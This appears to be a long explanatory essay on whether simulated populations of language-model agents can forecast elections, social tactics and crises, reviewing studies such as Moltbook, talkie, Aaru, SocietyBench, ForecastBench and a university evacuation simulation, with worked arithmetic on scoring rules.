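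Sameness is therefore at least partly a result of how people use the models, and a modeller can reduce it. But a forecaster also needs the simulated ideas to match the real ones. GPT-4o's 208 combinations may not be the same 208 that people produced, and a simulated port with more ideas than the real one is inaccurate too. The studies also used different tasks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. A modeller who fills the port with personas built from census facts is much closer to Dong and Yakura's experiment than to Deng's, and should expect too few tactics.

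### A social network of AI agents

A new tactic matters only once others copy it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026 and let researchers see whether agents copy one another outside a laboratory. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Moltbook's agents mostly work as personal assistants or programmers for their owners and don't represent particular people, so the site isn't a simulation of any human society.

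The most famous apparent invention on Moltbook was a religion called Crustafarianism, which had five tenets and likened consciousness to a crustacean's moulting. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of 27,269 agents, presents it as one of several institutions that arose within three to five days. The study counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers, and leaves open whether the agents were forming shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data. Religions described in that data usually have tenets and sacred texts, so at least the form was not new.

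People may also have started some of the viral phenomena on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to judge whether agents were running by themselves, since agents post more regularly on an automatic schedule than when a person prompts them. None of the six viral phenomena it examined began with an agent whose timing was clearly automatic, and four, including Crustafarianism, showed strong signs of human involvement. After a restart that forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand, manifestos against humanity became about one-seventh as common.

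*Mind Viruses* (2026) looked for ideas that had spread from agent to agent. Some Crustafarian posts included instructions to install a file and recruit others, but fewer than ten of the posts with the installation instructions came from other agents. The study concludes that probably no idea had propagated itself on Moltbook, despite several attempts.

Researchers disagree about how much the agents influenced each other. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that new words and phrases kept appearing, but that votes and conversations with other agents hardly changed what agents wrote. No agent stayed influential for long. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. Both findings may be right,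 because an agent can copy a forum's style without taking up anyone's ideas.

If the dockworker agents behaved as Li and colleagues describe, a proposal to occupy the cranes would attract some comments and then disappear. But in the EXAM simulations, most populations moved about 70 per cent of the way towards a handful of extremists. How readily a tactic spreads among agents therefore seems to depend heavily on their setup, and neither setup shows how readily it would spread among real dockworkers.

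### Models that stop in 1930

Popper and MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict a radically new idea without already having it. A researcher can avoid this problem by testing a model on the past. If the model was trained only on text written up to 1930, the researcher can ask it about the following years and check its answers against history.

Several teams have built such models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a smaller model with an earlier cut-off and used 2,344 historical events to check that its knowledge covered the period before the cut-off and nothing later. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including ChronoGPT,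 which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Financial researchers want yearly versions because a model trained on text about a crash can't give a fair forecast of it.

Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie, meaning how low a probability the model assigned to the text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This isn't yet a test of forecasting. A description of the Flint strike might score as unsurprising just because strikes and General Motors were familiar in 1930.

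When asked directly about the future, talkie described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. It failed to predict one of the most pivotal events of the century even though its training text accidentally included later material. Levine and colleagues found that the model had learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

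Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose similar tests of whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs.

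Levine and colleagues suggest using later inventions, such as the helicopter and the photocopier, as tests. Talkie's achievements so far are smaller. After seeing example computer programs, which didn't exist in 1930, it wrote one that decodes a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus. A failure on relativity would mean little at present, because models trained only on old text are far weaker than the best modern ones.

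Passing Hassabis's test would show that a model can invent, which is different from predicting what others will invent. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on discoveries published after their training ended, and its title states the result. Predicting which new things will matter is also hard. *Predicting History* applied machine learning to large historical archives. The models found some of the documents that later proved important, but missed many others and flagged too many unimportant ones.

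### A social version of the 1911 test

A convincing social test would be to build a simulated population only from what people knew at the time and see whether it can predict a tactic that later spread. Researchers would have to choose the case carefully, as the Flint sit-down strike shows. Workers at a General Electric plant in New York State had held a sit-down strike in 1906, and Italian workers had occupied factories in 1920. A model with a 1930 cut-off could have both events in its training data. Since it wouldn't need to invent the sit-down, Flint would test whether its simulated car workers took up the tactic in large numbers.

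The population is also hard to reconstruct. Newspapers and books from 1930 contain far more writing by editors and lawyers than by assembly-line workers, so the model would have little evidence for simulating the workers who made the tactic succeed.

Knowledge of later events can also enter through the modeller. If the list of permitted actions leaves out occupying the plant, no agent can do it, but if a modeller who has read about Flint adds it, the agents no longer have to come up with the idea themselves. Li and Tao make the related point that a simulation consisting only of conversation may be unable to represent interventions. A better design would let agents propose any action in their own words and use another model to decide what happens next. That second model would need the same cut-off, or it might let the occupation succeed because its training data included the success of the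 one in Flint.

One famous case would prove little, because luck partly determines what catches on, as it did with the songs in Music Lab. Suppose a researcher finds 20 past disputes and, for each, lists ten tactics that people were discussing, one of which later spread. Someone guessing at random would get two right on average, and five or more only about 4 per cent of the time. Twenty cases could therefore be enough to detect fairly modest skill at predicting what spreads. To test whether the predicted probabilities are sound, the researcher would also have to include disputes in which no new tactic spread.

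Nobody appears to have published such a test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) discusses the closest idea, a proposal by Varnum and colleagues to use historical models in psychological studies in place of people from past populations. The models would answer questions about how those people thought, but would not have to predict what they did next.

Recent tactics might be easier to start with, because there are models with yearly training cut-offs. A researcher could give a model whose training data ends in 2010 the political situation of early 2011, then count how many runs produce protest camps in city squares, which spread from Cairo to Madrid and New York that year. The researcher should also ask the same model directly which tactic will catch on, to check whether simulating a population improves the forecast.

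## Forecasts checked against real elections and events

Elections are the easiest real events for testing a simulated population because they have a fixed date and officials count the votes. The test is most informative if the forecaster publishes the forecast beforehand. Someone who reconstructs an election afterwards knows the result while choosing the base model and writing the prompts, and can adjust them until the output looks right.

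### Aaru's hits and misses

Aaru, the company that surveys simulated voters, first drew attention for its forecast of a Democratic primary in New York in June 2024. George Latimer beat the sitting congressman, Jamaal Bowman, by 58.7 to 41.3 per cent. Albergotti reports in *No need to poll humans, bots will do* that Aaru asked thousands of agents how they would vote and came within 371 votes of the result. The company later reported that its forecast for New York's mayoral primary was within 2,000 votes of the result.

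Both stories reached the press after the votes. A forecaster who tries many races will get some of them almost exactly right by luck. If a mediocre forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of three percentage points, the chance that at least one of 20 forecasts lands within a quarter of a point of the result is about 75 per cent. Judging Aaru's two hits would require the list of all the races it simulated.

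*An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) published Aaru's probabilities the evening before that November's presidential election. The company had built at least 1,000 agents for each of seven battleground states, given them news up to midnight on Sunday and run the simulation several times. Donald Trump won all seven states.

| State | Aaru's probability of a Trump win | Squared error |
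|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 73.3% | 0.07 |
| North Carolina | 62.1% | 0.14 |
| Georgia | 61.8% | 0.15 |
| Wisconsin | 49.1% | 0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 47.6% | 0.27 |
| Nevada | 46.6% | 0.29 |
| Michigan | 36.7% | 0.40 |

The last column is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Aaru's score for the seven states is 0.226, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. That small advantage is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a national swing to Trump moved all seven states together.

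Aaru also forecast three Senate races. It gave the Republicans Tim Sheehy and Deb Fischer a 92.5 and 93.6 per cent chance of winning, respectively, and both won. It gave the Democrat Sherrod Brown a 54.2 per cent chance, but he lost. Its forecasts for all ten races have a Brier score of 0.188.

Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) reported that Aaru got most of its predictions wrong, including its forecast that Kamala Harris would win overall. Co-founder Cameron Fink replied, "A coin flip is a coin flip." This is a reasonable defence, since a candidate with a 52 per cent chance loses almost half the time. By the same reasoning, Aaru would have deserved little credit if Harris had won. Established forecasters who relied on polls also put her narrowly ahead, so the agents seem to have been about as uncertain as those forecasters.

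### A reconstruction of the same election

*FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did better on the same seven states. Its simulation got every state right except Nevada, where it put Harris ahead by 0.17 points. But the paper came out in December 2025, thirteen months after the election.

Each state had 1,000 agents. Each agent's persona consisted of eight facts, such as age, occupation and religion, and the prompt added the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion. The agent then stated how likely it was to vote for each candidate. The agents never communicated, so the study surveyed personas rather than simulating a society.

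The main base model dated from April 2024, so it can't have learned the election result from its training data. But the researchers knew the result, and their own tests show how much the forecast depended on their choices. With the standard background text, four of six base models put Harris ahead in Georgia, including a September 2024 version of the main model. The April version gave Trump a ten-point lead there, and he won by about two. Counting only whether a model called each state correctly would miss this error of about eight points.

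Wording mattered even more. Zhou and colleagues wrote eight versions of the background text, all meant to be neutral, and the agents' support for Harris in Pennsylvania ranged from 36.2 to 58.6 per cent depending on the version. Some agents switched candidates when the answer form listed the two names in the opposite order. The researchers report these faults openly and call their choice of base model "fortuitous". A modeller who knows the result can find a wording that reproduces it, but nobody can identify that wording before the election.

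### The 2026 midterms

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) forecast the November 2026 US House elections during the campaign, so they could not fit the forecast to the result. They gave personas biographies and memories of major events, and gave some personas news to read. The agents answered questions about turnout and candidates in stages. The team then weighted the answers with a statistical model to match the national population and each district.

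The personas put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, while the polling average at the time had them ahead by 8.7. The day after the vote, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that the party was on track to win by about 13 points. By 13 November, the projected lead had grown to about 14 points (Morris, 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*).

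| Forecast | Democratic lead | Error, if the final lead is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Personas of Jonaitis and colleagues | 18.7 | +4.7 |
| Polling average at the time of their study | 8.7 | −5.3 |
| Final polling average | 8.9 | −5.1 |
| Final poll by Morris and his partners | 12 | −2.0 |
| Final poll by the firm AtlasIntel | 14.1 | +0.1 |

The personas and the average poll missed by about the same amount in opposite directions, but this does not show that the two methods are equally good. Language models tend to lean left, and Jonaitis and colleagues call this bias a persistent problem with their method. A simulation that always favours the Democrats will look accurate when the polls underrate them, as in 2026, and poor when the polls underrate Trump, as in 2024. Jonaitis and colleagues also say that their comparisons do not conclusively establish predictive accuracy.

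Two members of the team had published AI-based estimates of the presidential vote before the 2024 election. In *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, Cerina and Duch found these estimates "broadly exchangeable" with those of other polling organisations. Agreement with the polls is a limited test of accuracy, because a method that agreed with them in 2026 would have been wrong by five points.

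A simulation had little room to improve on existing forecasts for the simpler question of who would win the House in 2026. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) compared forecasting models and prediction markets (exchanges where people bet on events). All of them gave the Democrats an 84 to 98 per cent chance of winning, and the Democrats won.

### Measuring opinion and predicting a count

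In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) argues that debates about simulated voters confuse measuring what people think with predicting a number that officials will count. The number of ballots cast for a candidate is a plain fact, whereas the share of likely voters who would choose that candidate today summarizes many states of mind, and it is hard to say exactly what it refers to. Someone predicting the ballot count doesn't have to talk to voters, and may do well with the president's approval rating and the growth of the economy.

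Morris argues that the better midterm polls measured opinion well but predicted the result poorly. They had reached the right people, he says, and most of the error came from the models pollsters used to decide which respondents would actually vote, especially models that relied heavily on past voting. In his own September and October surveys, those who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result.

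Aaru provides a contrasting example. The accounting firm Ernst & Young asked people in 30 countries whether they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died, and 82 per cent said yes. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh told Roytburg that only 20 to 30 per cent actually do, and that his agents, which had not seen the survey results, gave a figure of about 40 per cent. That was about 42 points below the survey result. It was still at least ten points too high as a prediction of what clients do, but much closer than the survey.

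Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* objects that a simulation, unlike a poll, gathers no new data about what people think. If opinion in the port turned against the strike yesterday, a pollster who telephones the dockworkers today will hear about it. The agents can reflect the change only if it appears in the news the modeller gives them or the base model can infer it from earlier information.

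This objection rules out simulation as a way of measuring new opinion, but a forecasting model can be useful without fresh interviews if it is more accurate than simpler methods. For a population of language-model agents, the obvious simpler method is to give the same base model the same news and ask it for a probability.

### The same base model with and without a population

*SocietyBench*, a set of forecasting tests, compares models' forecasts with what happened in five real events: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ruling on the app TikTok, the threat to remove the computer maker Super Micro from the Nasdaq stock exchange, and the escalation of American tariffs. Each event has a dated timeline of news and social media posts, cut at 25 dates, which gives 125 prediction points in all. At each point, a model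 received the timeline up to that date and had to forecast what came next.

All five events had already happened, so the models might have learned the outcomes from their training data. To guard against this, the team replaced the names of people, companies and places, and shifted all the dates of each event by the same random amount, up to 180 days. Three language models then tried to identify the real event, and the team changed more details whenever one of them succeeded. Restoring the real names and dates raised the scores for probabilities by only one point on average, which suggests that the models were not relying much on memory. However, the scores would also have changed little if the models had recognised the events despite the altered details.

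The models answered about 25,000 questions on whether something would happen within a given period, and also predicted the dates of later events. The score for probabilities is

score = 100 × (1 − average distance between probability and outcome)

where the outcome is 1 or 0, and questions about the near future count for more. Always answering 50 per cent earns 50 points. Guessing the middle of the possible period earns about 50 on the questions about dates. The overall score is the average of the two.

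| System | Overall score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 70.6 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 63.4 |
| MiroFish, running on Doubao | 63.1 |
| LangGraph (one agent that plans its steps), on Doubao | 62.1 |
| AutoGen (a debate between agents), on Doubao | 60.5 |

MiroFish scored 63.1 with its population of agents, while its base model, Doubao, scored 63.4 alone. On each of the five events, MiroFish matched the base model or trailed it by at most about one point. Replacing Doubao with GPT-5.5 would have raised the score by 11.6 points.

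This is the most direct evidence available on whether a simulated population improves a forecast. The simulation and the method it was compared with had the same base model, timelines, questions and scoring, so the population was the main difference between them, and it did not improve the forecasts. In most other tests, the two methods differ in several ways at once, such as the base model, the information or the questions.

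This is still only one experiment, and it covered only five events, none of them a revolution or a financial collapse. The agents ran on Doubao, one of the weakest of the six models, and agents running on a better one might improve the forecasts. The team also set the temperature to zero, which makes agents as uniform as possible, and had each system answer once at each prediction point. To give a simulation its best chance, a modeller would run it many times with random variation and count the outcomes.

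Another doubt is that the main *SocietyBench* score doesn't reward honest probabilities. Suppose an event has a 30 per cent chance. A forecaster who answers 30 per cent will be off by 0.7 three times in ten and by 0.3 otherwise, or 0.42 on average, for a score of 58. One who answers zero will be off by 0.3 on average and score 70. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The team re-scored the single models with two proper rules and got the same ranking, but didn't report such scores for MiroFish. MiroFish and its base model might therefore not tie under a proper rule.

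### Stories that continue and stories that break

About half of the *SocietyBench* statements were true. The six models gave an average probability of about 60 per cent to events that happened and 24 per cent to events that didn't, which correspond to scores of 60.3 on the true statements and 76.1 on the false ones. Claude-Opus-4.8 gave the lowest probabilities, averaging less than 50 per cent for events that happened.

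The team invented some of the false statements, which made them easy to reject, probably easier than recognising that a real crisis will subside. Because true and false statements were evenly mixed, the scores are also a poor guide to forecasting rare events. If only one statement in a hundred were true, always answering "no" would score 99 points instead of 50.

The models did worst on questions that asked whether the same event would occur within 7 days, within 14 days and so on, up to 90 days. Without these questions, the average score would have been 7.2 points higher. The team attributes this to the models overestimating the chance that the current story will continue in the near future. For instance, if the port's newspapers keep reporting talk of a strike, a model may predict a walkout this week when it is two months away or never happens.

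A simple rule that projects the past week's events forward scored 54.2 on probabilities, lower than all six models, so the models were doing more than extrapolating from recent news. But pivotal events often break with current trends, and a forecaster who expects those trends to continue, and who doubts events that then happen, will tend to miss them.

The advertising group WPP also compared MiroFish with a single model, in a much smaller test. Before the American stock market opened on 14 May 2026, WPP gave both the same news summary and had each predict whether the S&P 500 index would rise or fall. Both predicted a fall, but the index rose by 0.77 per cent. Neither picked any of the day's five biggest gainers. MiroFish picked five of the largest companies in the index, and the single model picked two shares that weren't in it. WPP concedes that one day proves nothing. MiroFish also ran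 on a lighter version of the model, so the comparison wasn't exact.

### Guessing what other people will do

A simulation adds no facts beyond those the base model and the modeller already have. It could still help by making the model work through how each person would react to the others, if the model predicts those reactions well. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested this skill with records of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect together.

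A specially trained model predicted the whole next board correctly in 65.1 per cent of cases when it had every player's orders. When it had only one player's orders and had to guess what the other six would do, it was right in 20.8 per cent of cases. In the rounds when units move and fight, it was right in just 1.8 per cent, no better than assuming that the other players would do nothing. Larger models and a longer record of past moves helped little.

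Predicting a whole board is hard because one wrong unit makes the prediction wrong, whereas a strike forecaster may need only a rough total. Still, the model had mostly learned how orders combine and was poor at predicting the orders themselves. At the port, that would be like knowing what happens if 400 people walk out, but not whether they will.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, train a model on prediction-market prices to learn how public expectations move after news, without modelling individuals. Their model predicted the direction of these movements somewhat better than GPT-5.5 did on one of two markets. It forecasts the reaction to an event that has already happened. Yu and colleagues regard the outcome of sudden shocks, such as political upheavals, as often unpredictable.

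### Single models against expert forecasters

Language models have become very good at forecasting without a simulated population. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It avoids leakage by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from data such as share prices and counts of violent incidents.

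In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. None of these steps involves personas.

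The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer answers. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares fast-improving machines with human forecasts that have not been updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges the weakness and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

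Another criticism is that entrants can see the market's current price and do well by staying close to it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, and found that none had reliably beaten the price. On these questions, the best people and the best machines may therefore add little to the information already in the price.

In a newer contest, the summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, humans and AIs competed at the same time. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

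Tests on past questions give quicker answers, but they are less trustworthy when a system can search the web, because it may find a page written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that narrowly beat superforecasters on old questions, although 1.65 per cent of its search results contained leaked information. If a system reads 20 results per question and the leaks are spread randomly, 28 per cent of questions would have at least one leaked result.

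Combining many forecasts can help when they come from different models. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), the combined forecast of 12 models on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. But having many forecasters doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 AI forecasters was 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the ten best. A thousand personas on one base model are a weaker crowd than 12 different models, because they share that model's mistakes.

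Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems. He thinks the next task is to find out how far this success extends to other kinds of question. Anyone selling simulated populations now has to show that the simulations predict better than such an AI forecaster, a much higher standard than beating a coin toss.

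### Why rare events are hard to score

The Brier score works well for elections, where most probabilities lie far from zero. It says very little about rare events. If an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster always states *p*, the average Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

For an event with a 1 per cent chance, a forecaster who always says 0 per cent gets an average Brier score of 0.0100, and one who always says 1 per cent gets 0.0099 (lower is better). That difference of 0.0001 is tiny. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a gap 170 times as large, 0.017, represented about a year of progress in language models. A forecaster who thinks revolutions are impossible could therefore rank near the top of a table based on the Brier score.

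This forecaster's result is very different under the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Again, lower is better. Someone who says 1 per cent scores 4.6 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Someone who says 0.1 per cent scores 6.9 if it happens. Someone who says zero gets an infinite score if it happens, and their average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are.

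| Stated probability of a 1% event | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0100 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 0.0100 | 0.059 |
| 10% | 0.0180 | 0.127 |

Both rules are proper, so 1 per cent gets the best score in each column. The first four answers have nearly the same Brier score, but the logarithmic score penalises forecasts that put the risk far too low.

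That penalty causes trouble for simulations. If a modeller simulates the port 100 times and never sees a general strike, the simulated frequency is zero, and a single real strike would make the score infinite. A common remedy is to add one imaginary run with a strike and one without, which turns 0 out of 100 into 1 out of 102, or about 1 per cent. If the modeller instead sees no strike in 1,000 runs, the same remedy gives 0.1 per cent, so the forecast falls tenfold even though the modeller has learned nothing new about the real port.

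No scoring rule can make up for a lack of cases. Suppose a simulation puts the yearly risk of a government's fall at 1 per cent and the true figure is 2 per cent. A standard statistical test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate needs about 800 independent cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error. On average, 800 cases would include 8 events at the lower rate and 16 at the higher, and in smaller samples chance could more easily hide the difference.

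With about 200 countries, collecting 800 cases would take four years, but the cases would not be independent. Six communist governments, for example, collapsed within about a year of each other. If the correlation between any two cases were just 0.01, 800 cases would give as much information about the rate as 89 independent ones.

Showing that a forecaster can tell dangerous cases from safe ones is easier than checking its exact probabilities. Suppose that ten governments fall in 1,000 cases, and that eight of the ten were among the 200 cases that a simulation had rated most at risk. Random ratings would do this well less than one time in 10,000. A few years of results could therefore show that the simulation's warnings are useful, even if nobody could yet check whether a forecast of 1 per cent should have been 2 per cent.

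Nobody appears to have published a record of this kind for any simulated population. It would need hundreds of dated probabilities, published before the events, with the failed forecasts included. Each probability would also need to be compared with the base rate and the base model's direct answer, to show whether simulating a population improved the forecast. The least likely outcome in Aaru's ten published forecasts for 2024 was a defeat for Deb Fischer in Nebraska, at 6.4 per cent, and she won.

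## Use in policy work

A simulated population with no record of accurate forecasts can still be somewhat useful to planners, because much of planning consists of finding mistakes in the plan. Someone can see that an emergency exit is in the wrong place without knowing the probability of a fire. The best-documented example of this use comes from a university.

### A graduation ceremony with 13,000 agents

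Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, describe their work with a university's emergency-preparedness team from May 2024 to August 2025. An official's remark identifies the university as Carnegie Mellon, where the three researchers also work. Five officials took part, including the senior director for disaster recovery and the director for social media. Before the project, the team mostly adjusted the previous year's plans and talked through emergencies in meetings, and did not routinely use simulations.

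| Version | Agents | What it simulated | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Students discussing a lockdown online | Officials saw no way to check it |
| 2 | 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium | Officials missed aisles, disabled people and volunteers |
| 3 | 3,000 | Students and volunteers in the real layout | Officials used it in training, but it had no families |
| 4 | Nearly 13,000 | Students, families and volunteers | Officials found its routine exit realistic |
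| 5 | Nearly 13,000 | Storms and bomb threats | Officials changed procedures |

The officials rejected the first version because much of the online talk in a real emergency would happen in private channels. They and the researchers then chose the annual graduation ceremony, which they could watch. In the third version, crowds built up well short of the exits because students heading for distant exits collided on the way. This helped the officials think about where to place volunteers, and they showed recordings when training the volunteers for the May 2025 ceremony.

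The researchers attended that ceremony. More than half of the people there were relatives and friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seats as students went to find their families. None of the agents had a family, so the researchers rebuilt the simulation. In June, three officials judged that the simulation's routine exit matched what they saw every year.

In August the team compared plans by measuring how long it took 80 per cent of the agents to leave after a storm warning. Moving the volunteers, one of the officials' first ideas, made little difference. Opening an unused exit at the northwest corner cut the time by 23 per cent, and the university began a feasibility review of that exit. The officials also adopted separate procedures for different kinds of emergency and began training volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is confined to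 one place.

Li, Das and Shirado knew of no earlier case in which policymakers had put such a simulation into practice. But nobody knows whether the changes made anyone safer. No emergency occurred, so the researchers couldn't compare the agents with people under threat, and they didn't test whether the trained volunteers acted differently. Even the match with the routine exit is weak evidence, because the researchers had just rebuilt the simulation after watching that year's ceremony. They also didn't compare the simulation with an older crowd model. A rule-based program moved the agents around the stadium, so a simulation without a language model might have identified the same exit.

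### Rehearsing a flood

Suppose a river town simulates a flood evacuation with 20,000 agents. The announcement tells residents to leave the old town by the nearest bridge and adds that the schools are moving pupils to safety. In most runs, some of the agents playing parents drive to the schools because the announcement doesn't say where the pupils have gone, and their cars block the bridge. The town then adds a sentence to the announcement telling parents to collect their children at the sports hall.

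The town can defend this use of a simulation because nobody has to trust the agents. Once someone points out the gap in the announcement, anyone can confirm it by reading the text. The town can also ask 40 real parents what they would do. If one parent in ten would drive to the school, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the 40 will say so. The extra sentence takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including however unlikely a flood may be.

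Suppose a town simulates a crowd with language-model agents, and 8 of 100 runs end with a crush on a bridge. The 8 per cent is a simulated frequency, which would change with the base model or with the crowd density at which the program records a crush. It is not the probability of panic in the real town, so a consultant who told the council that the town faces an 8 per cent risk of panic would be misreporting the result.

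The 8 per cent figure also applies only if the town has to evacuate. If the figure were correct and the town evacuated once every 50 years on average, the yearly risk of a crush would be 0.16 per cent. Suppose a crush would cost the town $100 million, and a wider bridge that would prevent it costs $1 million a year. A council that mistook 8 per cent for the yearly risk would expect the bridge to save $8 million a year and would build it. At 0.16 per cent, the expected saving is $160,000 a year, which is less than the bridge costs.

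The council needs a probability to decide on the bridge but not the announcement, because the bridge is expensive. Flood records can supply the "once in 50 years" figure, but the town probably has no records from which to estimate the chance of a crowd crush. Publishing an estimate could also change the outcome, for instance if families left early to avoid the bridge.

Simulated results can reach the public without being labeled as simulated. Silver Bulletin describes an Axios story that reported, based on Aaru's findings, that most "people" trust their own doctors and nurses. The story didn't mention that these people were language-model agents.

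### Is a flawed scenario better than none?

Defenders of such rehearsals can point out that the usual alternative is a meeting around a map. One of the university officials complained that in those meetings "we're dealing with a kind of blank human", who behaves like everybody else.

Even the simulation's mistakes were useful. One official, seeing all the agents move at the same speed, asked about people with disabilities. Another pointed out that students would look for their families, and the first added that families would agree to meet at a landmark such as the goal post. The officials already knew about the families and landmarks but had not mentioned them when the researchers first asked what the simulation should include.

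*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) turned the stadium simulation into a tool that a group can use during a meeting. It has 12,278 agents. While it is running, users can rewrite an announcement, add an exit or start a fire, and look up the reason an agent gave for its choice. To keep the tool fast, the program calls the language model only when an agent's situation changes. Five preparedness professionals tried it on three disasters and found weaknesses in their planning that they had not recognised.

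The two studies are good evidence that officials learn something from flawed simulations, but neither had a comparison group. Officials might have found the same gaps through 16 months of ordinary tabletop exercises, with researchers asking them about families and wheelchairs.

The main objection is that vivid detail makes people more confident in a scenario without making it more accurate. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and asked another group the same question with one added detail, that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave clearly higher probabilities, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. A simulated evacuation has thousands of added details.

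The university team may also have trusted its simulation more than the evidence justified. One official said that the match with the routine exit "gives us some baseline trust", and the team went on to simulate bomb threats. Li, Das and Shirado recommend building trust in this way, starting with events that people can check. But a routine exit provides evidence about walking speeds and bottlenecks, and hardly any about how frightened people behave. The researchers warn that trust can lead officials to overlook errors, and they found that when the simulated surroundings lacked detail, the agents' fluent behaviour made it harder for officials to judge what the results could support.

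### Billions of personas

Other projects have tried to make simulated populations more useful by making them much larger. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person on earth, with up to 1,290 attributes each. The team built them for testing products such as chatbots and websites. Each trial pairs a record with a language model and a task, and the main study consisted of 18,189 trials, about two for every million records. The personas don't interact, so a rumour or a panic can't spread among them.

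The team adjusted a public selection of a million records to bring it closer to world statistics on age, region, gender and urban living. People and language models also rated how well the profiles extracted from real biographies, reviews and surveys matched their sources. Another test covered ten style traits, such as politeness and emoji use. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 behaved as their personas required in 366 of 400 trials, and agents running on GPT-5.6-sol did so in 317.

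Giving an agent an unusual persona doesn't guarantee unusual behaviour. The GPT agents with long-winded personas did not ramble in any of the 20 trials. All five Claude agents that were supposed to be impolite while using desktop or phone apps stayed polite.

None of these checks compared the agents' choices with real people's, and none concerned extreme outcomes. When three base models played the same personas on one product page, the share of personas choosing a paid plan ranged from 23.2 to 93.9 per cent. Li, Hao and colleagues write that such results are only hypotheses about people until someone tests them on people.

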